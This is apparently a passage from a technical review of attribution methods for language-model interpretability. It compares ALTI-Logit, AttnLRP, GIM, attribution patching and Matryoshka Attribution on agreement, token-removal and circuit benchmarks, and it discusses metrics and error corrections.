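Arras and colleagues used about 29,000 natural sentences to build a test with known answers. A language model predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural, and each attribution method explains the difference between the logits of the two forms. A grammar parser identifies the verb's subject, which should receive the highest score.

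Errors in a benchmark's marked answers can change its results a lot. An earlier benchmark marked the first subject in each sentence as the answer, even when the verb belonged to a different clause. On that benchmark, ALTI-Logit had a mean reciprocal rank of about 0.60 on GPT-2 Small, where 1 means the marked subject always ranks first. With the corrected answers, it scored 0.81.

The next table shows how often the subject was among the two highest-scored tokens, counting only sentences where the model chose the right verb form. "Relevance propagation" refers to the version that holds attention weights constant.

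| Method | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2 1B | Llama-3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | 0.867 | 0.885 | 0.690 | 0.614 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.738 | 0.823 | 0.690 | 0.747 |
| AttnLRP | 0.705 | 0.779 | 0.884 | 0.885 |
| Gradient norm | 0.592 | 0.579 | 0.283 | 0.275 |
| Gradient×input | 0.262 | 0.321 | 0.365 | 0.377 |
| Random scores | 0.277 | 0.277 | 0.241 | 0.241 |

Methods that alter derivatives or hold parts of the network constant do much better than the ordinary gradient on all four models. Gradient×input is close to chance on GPT-2 Small. The order of the three better methods reverses between the two model families. ALTI-Logit is best and AttnLRP worst on GPT-2, while AttnLRP is clearly best on Llama 3. This pattern holds for both sizes of each model, so it is unlikely to be noise.

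Arras and colleagues say they can't yet explain the reversal, since the two architectures have mostly similar components. One clue is that ALTI-Logit also gave a high score to the start-of-text marker in their Llama examples, which could push the subject down the ranking. But this wouldn't explain why AttnLRP does better than the version with constant weights on Llama and worse on GPT-2, since those two methods differ mainly in whether they send relevance through the attention softmax. The best rule for one model may therefore not be the best for another.

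The choice of measure also affects the results. On GPT-2 Small, relevance propagation places a slightly larger share of its positive relevance on the subject than ALTI-Logit does (0.367 against 0.342). A fourth measure counts a subject token as correct if its score is positive, and any other token as correct if its score is zero or negative. On BERT and Llama, no method did clearly better than the 0.5 expected by chance. The gradient norm scored 0.041 on BERT because it is positive for every token and therefore correct only on the subject. Arras and colleagues conclude from these low scores that the measure rests on a false assumption, that the sign of a score changes between the subject and the other words.

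In real failures, the words that should have determined the output are seldom known. When Tan and colleagues used AttnLRP to study why models fail benchmark questions, they also explained the difference between the logits of the wrong token and a better one, but a benchmark usually supplies only the right answer and doesn't mark the words that should have led to it. Their prompts were also far longer, averaging more than 12,000 tokens in the longest set, compared with 11 for the agreement sentences on Llama and 1,184 for the longest texts in the token-removal tests by Edin and colleagues. High accuracy at finding a verb's subject is therefore weak evidence about a method's accuracy on prompts like these.

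### GIM on tokens and circuits

GIM flattens the attention softmax in the backward pass and also uses the half rule and the normalisation rule. It has been tested on both token removal and circuits. Edin and colleagues compared it with AttnLRP on token removal, using 30 combinations of a dataset and a Llama or Qwen model. GIM scored better on comprehensiveness in 17 combinations, worse in 9 and the same in 4. On sufficiency, it scored better in 21, worse in 5 and the same in 4. Most of the differences are small.

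How GIM compares with integrated gradients depends heavily on the model. On Gemma-2 2B, the two methods were within 0.05 of each other in comprehensiveness on five of the six datasets, although GIM had better sufficiency on all six. On Qwen-2.5 1.5B, integrated gradients had a comprehensiveness between 0 and 0.03 on five datasets, while GIM scored between 0.51 and 0.83. Scores this low may mean that the baseline or the number of integration steps was poorly suited to that model.

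For circuits, Edin and colleagues used GIM's gradients in edge attribution patching and tested it on the public test set of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. The tasks are the Mary and John sentences, addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B. The table averages over 11 combinations of model and task.

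| Method | CPR, higher is better | CMD, lower is better |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.27 | about 0.7 |
| Information Flow Routes | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| The same with integrated gradients over activations | 1.30 | 0.10 |
| The same with integrated gradients over inputs | 1.56 | 0.07 |
| GIM | 2.13 | 0.07 |

GIM has the best CPR in 10 of the 11 combinations. The exception is the Mary and John task on GPT-2, where edge activation patching scored 2.30 and GIM 2.24. On Qwen-2.5 0.5B, edge activation patching did much worse than GIM, scoring 1.21 against 2.02 on the Mary and John task and 0.85 against 2.47 on multiple choice. Approximation error can't explain this, because edge activation patching measures the exact effect of each edge on its own. The benchmark removes many edges at once, and their separate effects don't add up to the joint effect.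 These results support GIM's strategy of estimating what happens when several things change together.

On CMD, GIM only ties with integrated gradients, and plain edge attribution patching is almost as good. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM's advantage is in telling helpful edges from harmful ones. CPR rewards this, but CMD ignores the sign. They also object that CMD penalises a method for correctly identifying harmful edges, because these edges enter the circuit early and make it perform worse.

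This criticism of how the benchmark selects edges for CMD is fair, but CMD's target is closer to what faithfulness means here. A circuit with f = 2 favours the right answer more strongly than the model does, so it doesn't reproduce the model's behaviour. GIM's average CPR of 2.13 shows that it is good at finding edges that help the answer, but its CMD is no better than that of integrated gradients, so it is no better at finding circuits that behave like the full network.

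The ablation study measures each rule's contribution, but only for token scores. The next table counts how each rule changed comprehensiveness across 30 combinations of dataset and model. The middle column compares full GIM with GIM minus the rule. The last column compares an ordinary backward pass with one that adds only that rule.

| Rule | Within GIM: better, same, worse | Alone: better, same, worse |
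|---|---|---|
| Half rule | 30, 0, 0 | 22, 2, 6 |
| Normalisation rule | 22, 2, 6 | 16, 1, 13 |
| Temperature rule | 17, 4, 9 | 11, 4, 15 |

Every rule helps more often in combination than alone, but only the half rule always helps within GIM. On Qwen-2.5 3B, the normalisation rule never improved comprehensiveness, and removing it raised the score on film reviews from 0.76 to 0.88. But removing it made sufficiency scores worse on five of the six datasets for the same model, so judging the rule by only one of the two measures would lead to the wrong conclusion.

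Edin and colleagues ran the ablations on tokens rather than circuits because tokens take less computation. They expect the results to carry over to circuits because both rely on the same gradients. This is reasonable but untested, so it isn't known which rule is responsible for the CPR of 2.13.

### Learned rankings and the criticism of CPR

Matryoshka Attribution, which learns its scores by training on interventions, leads the benchmark's official ranking. Arora and colleagues report an average CPR of 5.6 on the secret test set, against 1.95 for the next entry, with an improvement of at least 45.9% on every combination of model and task. GIM's 2.13 comes from the public test set, so it isn't directly comparable with these figures.

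Arora and colleagues also tuned and reran the competing methods on the public test set. These included gradient×input, integrated gradients, AttnLRP, GIM, activation patching and two methods that learn which components to mask out. Matryoshka Attribution was significantly better than all of them, for both components and edges. Methods that alter the backward pass therefore no longer have the best results on this benchmark.

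The ordering below first place is less clear. When Arora and colleagues compared how selected methods rank whole components, the poorly performing gradient methods disagreed with Matryoshka Attribution mainly about MLPs, not attention heads. Strong methods with rankings close to Matryoshka Attribution's included AttnLRP, activation patching, the learned masks and a version of integrated gradients that samples random points on the path. The large gains from relevance patching on MLP outputs also suggest that ordinary gradients are least reliable at MLPs.

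A CPR of 5.6 also raises doubts about the measure. The score means that, averaged over circuit sizes, the circuits improve on the empty circuit by 5.6 times as much as the full model does. Matryoshka Attribution trains on the same logit difference that CPR measures, so it can learn to leave out anything that weakens the right answer. That is useful, but a high score doesn't show that the circuit works the way the model does.

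Arora and colleagues themselves make two criticisms of CPR. First, because the logit difference has no upper limit, very high faithfulness at some circuit sizes can hide poor faithfulness at others. Second, the integral weights each interval between tested sizes by its width, even though the sizes are spaced logarithmically. Circuits with 50% to 100% of the edges therefore get half of the weight, while those with 0.1% to 1% get less than a hundredth. But researchers usually look for small circuits, because those are the ones a person can study. A random ranking scores about 0.25 because faithfulness rises from 0 to 1 over the last interval (½ × (0 + 1)/2 = 0.25). This accounts for nearly all of the 0.27 that random rankings scored in GIM's tests.

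An alternative metric, compactness, measures how often the circuit ranks the right answer above the wrong one, averaged over the logarithm of circuit size, and can't exceed 1. Over the benchmark's range of sizes, circuits between 0.1% and 1% would get a third of the weight.

Arora and colleagues compared the methods on several kinds of component, including neurons and sparse autoencoder features. Matryoshka Attribution had the highest CPR for every kind, but its compactness was sometimes slightly worse than that of tuned integrated gradients. Training it more often on small circuits could make its compactness better than theirs, but somewhat lowered its CPR. Masks trained for a single circuit size had high CPR but lower compactness than even gradient×input. Training masks at many sizes improved both measures, but took about 50 times as much computation as Matryoshka Attribution and still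 didn't match it.

The learned scores also give only one ranking for a whole dataset, whereas a gradient method can explain a single prompt.

### How far single-head estimates are off

Circuit scores test groups of components. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured errors for individual heads and tested a correction that leaves the graph unaltered. If a is a component's activation, δ the change that patching makes to it, and M the metric, then

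M(a + δ) − M(a) ≈ ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

The first term is attribution patching. H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes as the activation changes. Software can compute Hδ without building H by differentiating ∇M · δ.

In the saturated attention head from earlier, the output is a sigmoid function of one score, which patching lowers from 6 to 0. The true effect is −0.498. Attribution patching estimates −0.015, and adding the second-order term of −0.044 brings the estimate to −0.059. This is still far off because the curvature at 6 is a poor guide to the function's shape near 0.

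Zhang and Wang therefore also divide the change into K equal steps and recompute both terms at the start of each step. With K = 5, the estimate for this head is −0.488, close to the true effect. In general, the bound on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/K².

They measured the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The table shows five of their 14 combinations of model and task. In the factual task, a random token replaces one word of the prompt.

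| Model and task | Attribution patching | Correction, one step | Correction, five steps | Integrated gradients, 10 steps | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Mary and John | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 54.7 |
| GPT-2, later year | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 | 41.4 |
| Pythia-410M, Mary and John | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 | 34.1 |
| Gemma-2 2B, factual | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 | 77.7 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, Mary and John | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Not run | 30.6 |

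Five-step correction and integrated gradients, which take the same amount of computation here, are about equally accurate on most tasks. Both follow the change from one activation to the other instead of relying on its starting point. A single step can reduce accuracy when the change is large, as it does on Pythia-410M. Even the best methods have errors of about 40% on the factual task with Gemma.

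GIM was less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of the 13 tasks where Zhang and Wang tested it. This is consistent with GIM's high CPR, because its temperature rule is designed to estimate joint effects. Zhang and Wang accept that GIM may still suit its intended use.

These errors change which heads a researcher would select, even in small models. On the Mary and John task, one head in layer 4 of GPT-2 belongs to the known circuit and has the seventh-largest true effect. Attribution patching underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranks it 27th, so a researcher who kept the top 20 heads would miss it. The one-step correction moves it up to 12th. On the later-year task, the top five heads estimated by attribution patching included 70.1% of the true top five, compared with 83.2% for five-step correction.

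Zhang and Wang also tried to correct MLP neurons using only the curvature of the activation function at the neuron. The error was above 750%, higher than with no correction. They found almost no correlation between this local curvature and the curvature of the whole network from that point on. Their comparison doesn't include relevance patching, which also changes one operation at a time but does so throughout the network.

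### Checking a new set of scores

A researcher with a new model and task can't rely on these averages, because the best method varies with both. The basic check is to run activation patching on the highest-scored components and replace their estimates with the measured effects. Patching the top components together also helps. If the joint effect is much larger than the sum of the separate effects, some components can substitute for one another, as in the OR example. If it is much smaller, several are probably necessary for the same result, as in AND.

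This can't find an important component that scored too low to be tested. Kramár and colleagues' check for missed components, which patches random subsets, puts a limit on how large such a miss could be. Suppose an experimenter patches 400 random subsets, each containing about half of the untested components, and the metric has a standard deviation of 1 across these runs. For any one component, about 200 runs include it and 200 don't, so the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

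√(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.1

If the observed difference is 0.05, a one-sided 95% upper bound on the effect is 0.05 + 1.645 × 0.1 ≈ 0.21. With 1,600 runs the bound would be about 0.13. The same runs give a bound for every component, so the number of runs needed doesn't depend on the number of components. The largest of these bounds is also a 95% upper bound on the largest missed effect, because it can be too low only if the largest effect exceeds its own component's bound, which has at most a 5% chance of happening.

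When components interact, the average difference for a component can differ from the effect of patching it alone, which changes what the bound means. Suppose two components are redundant, so the metric falls by 1 only if both are patched. Patching either alone has no effect, but the average difference for each is ½, because the other is in half of the subsets. Subset sampling therefore detects redundant components that individual patching misses. Now suppose that patching either one is enough to lower the metric by 1. The average difference is again ½, but patching one alone lowers the metric by 1, so the bound could be too low.

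Zhang and Wang use the second-order term to flag estimates that are likely to be wrong. Their reliability score is the size of that term relative to the original estimate:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|∇M · δ|)

Despite the score's name, a high value means that the estimate is unreliable. For the saturated head, R is 0.044/0.015, or about 3. For the GPT-2 head that attribution patching ranked 27th, it is 1.32. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of all components. These included 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large.

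The score depends on curvature at the starting point, so it can miss a flat region. In the saturating ReLU function at x = 2, the first and second derivatives are both 0, so the correction is 0 and the ratio R is 0/0. Zhang and Wang flag any component whose estimate is exactly zero, which would catch this case. But if another path adds even a small linear effect, the estimate is no longer zero, R is 0, and the component is classed as reliable.

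Another limitation is the computation required. Zhang and Wang report that correcting only the flagged heads gave 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation for GPT-2 on the Mary and John task. But R contains the same second-order term as the one-step correction, so computing R for every component already takes most of the computation needed for the correction. By their count, the correction takes two backward passes per head and prompt. Activation patching takes one forward pass per head and prompt and gives the exact effect, so for most single components it seems faster and more accurate than the correction.
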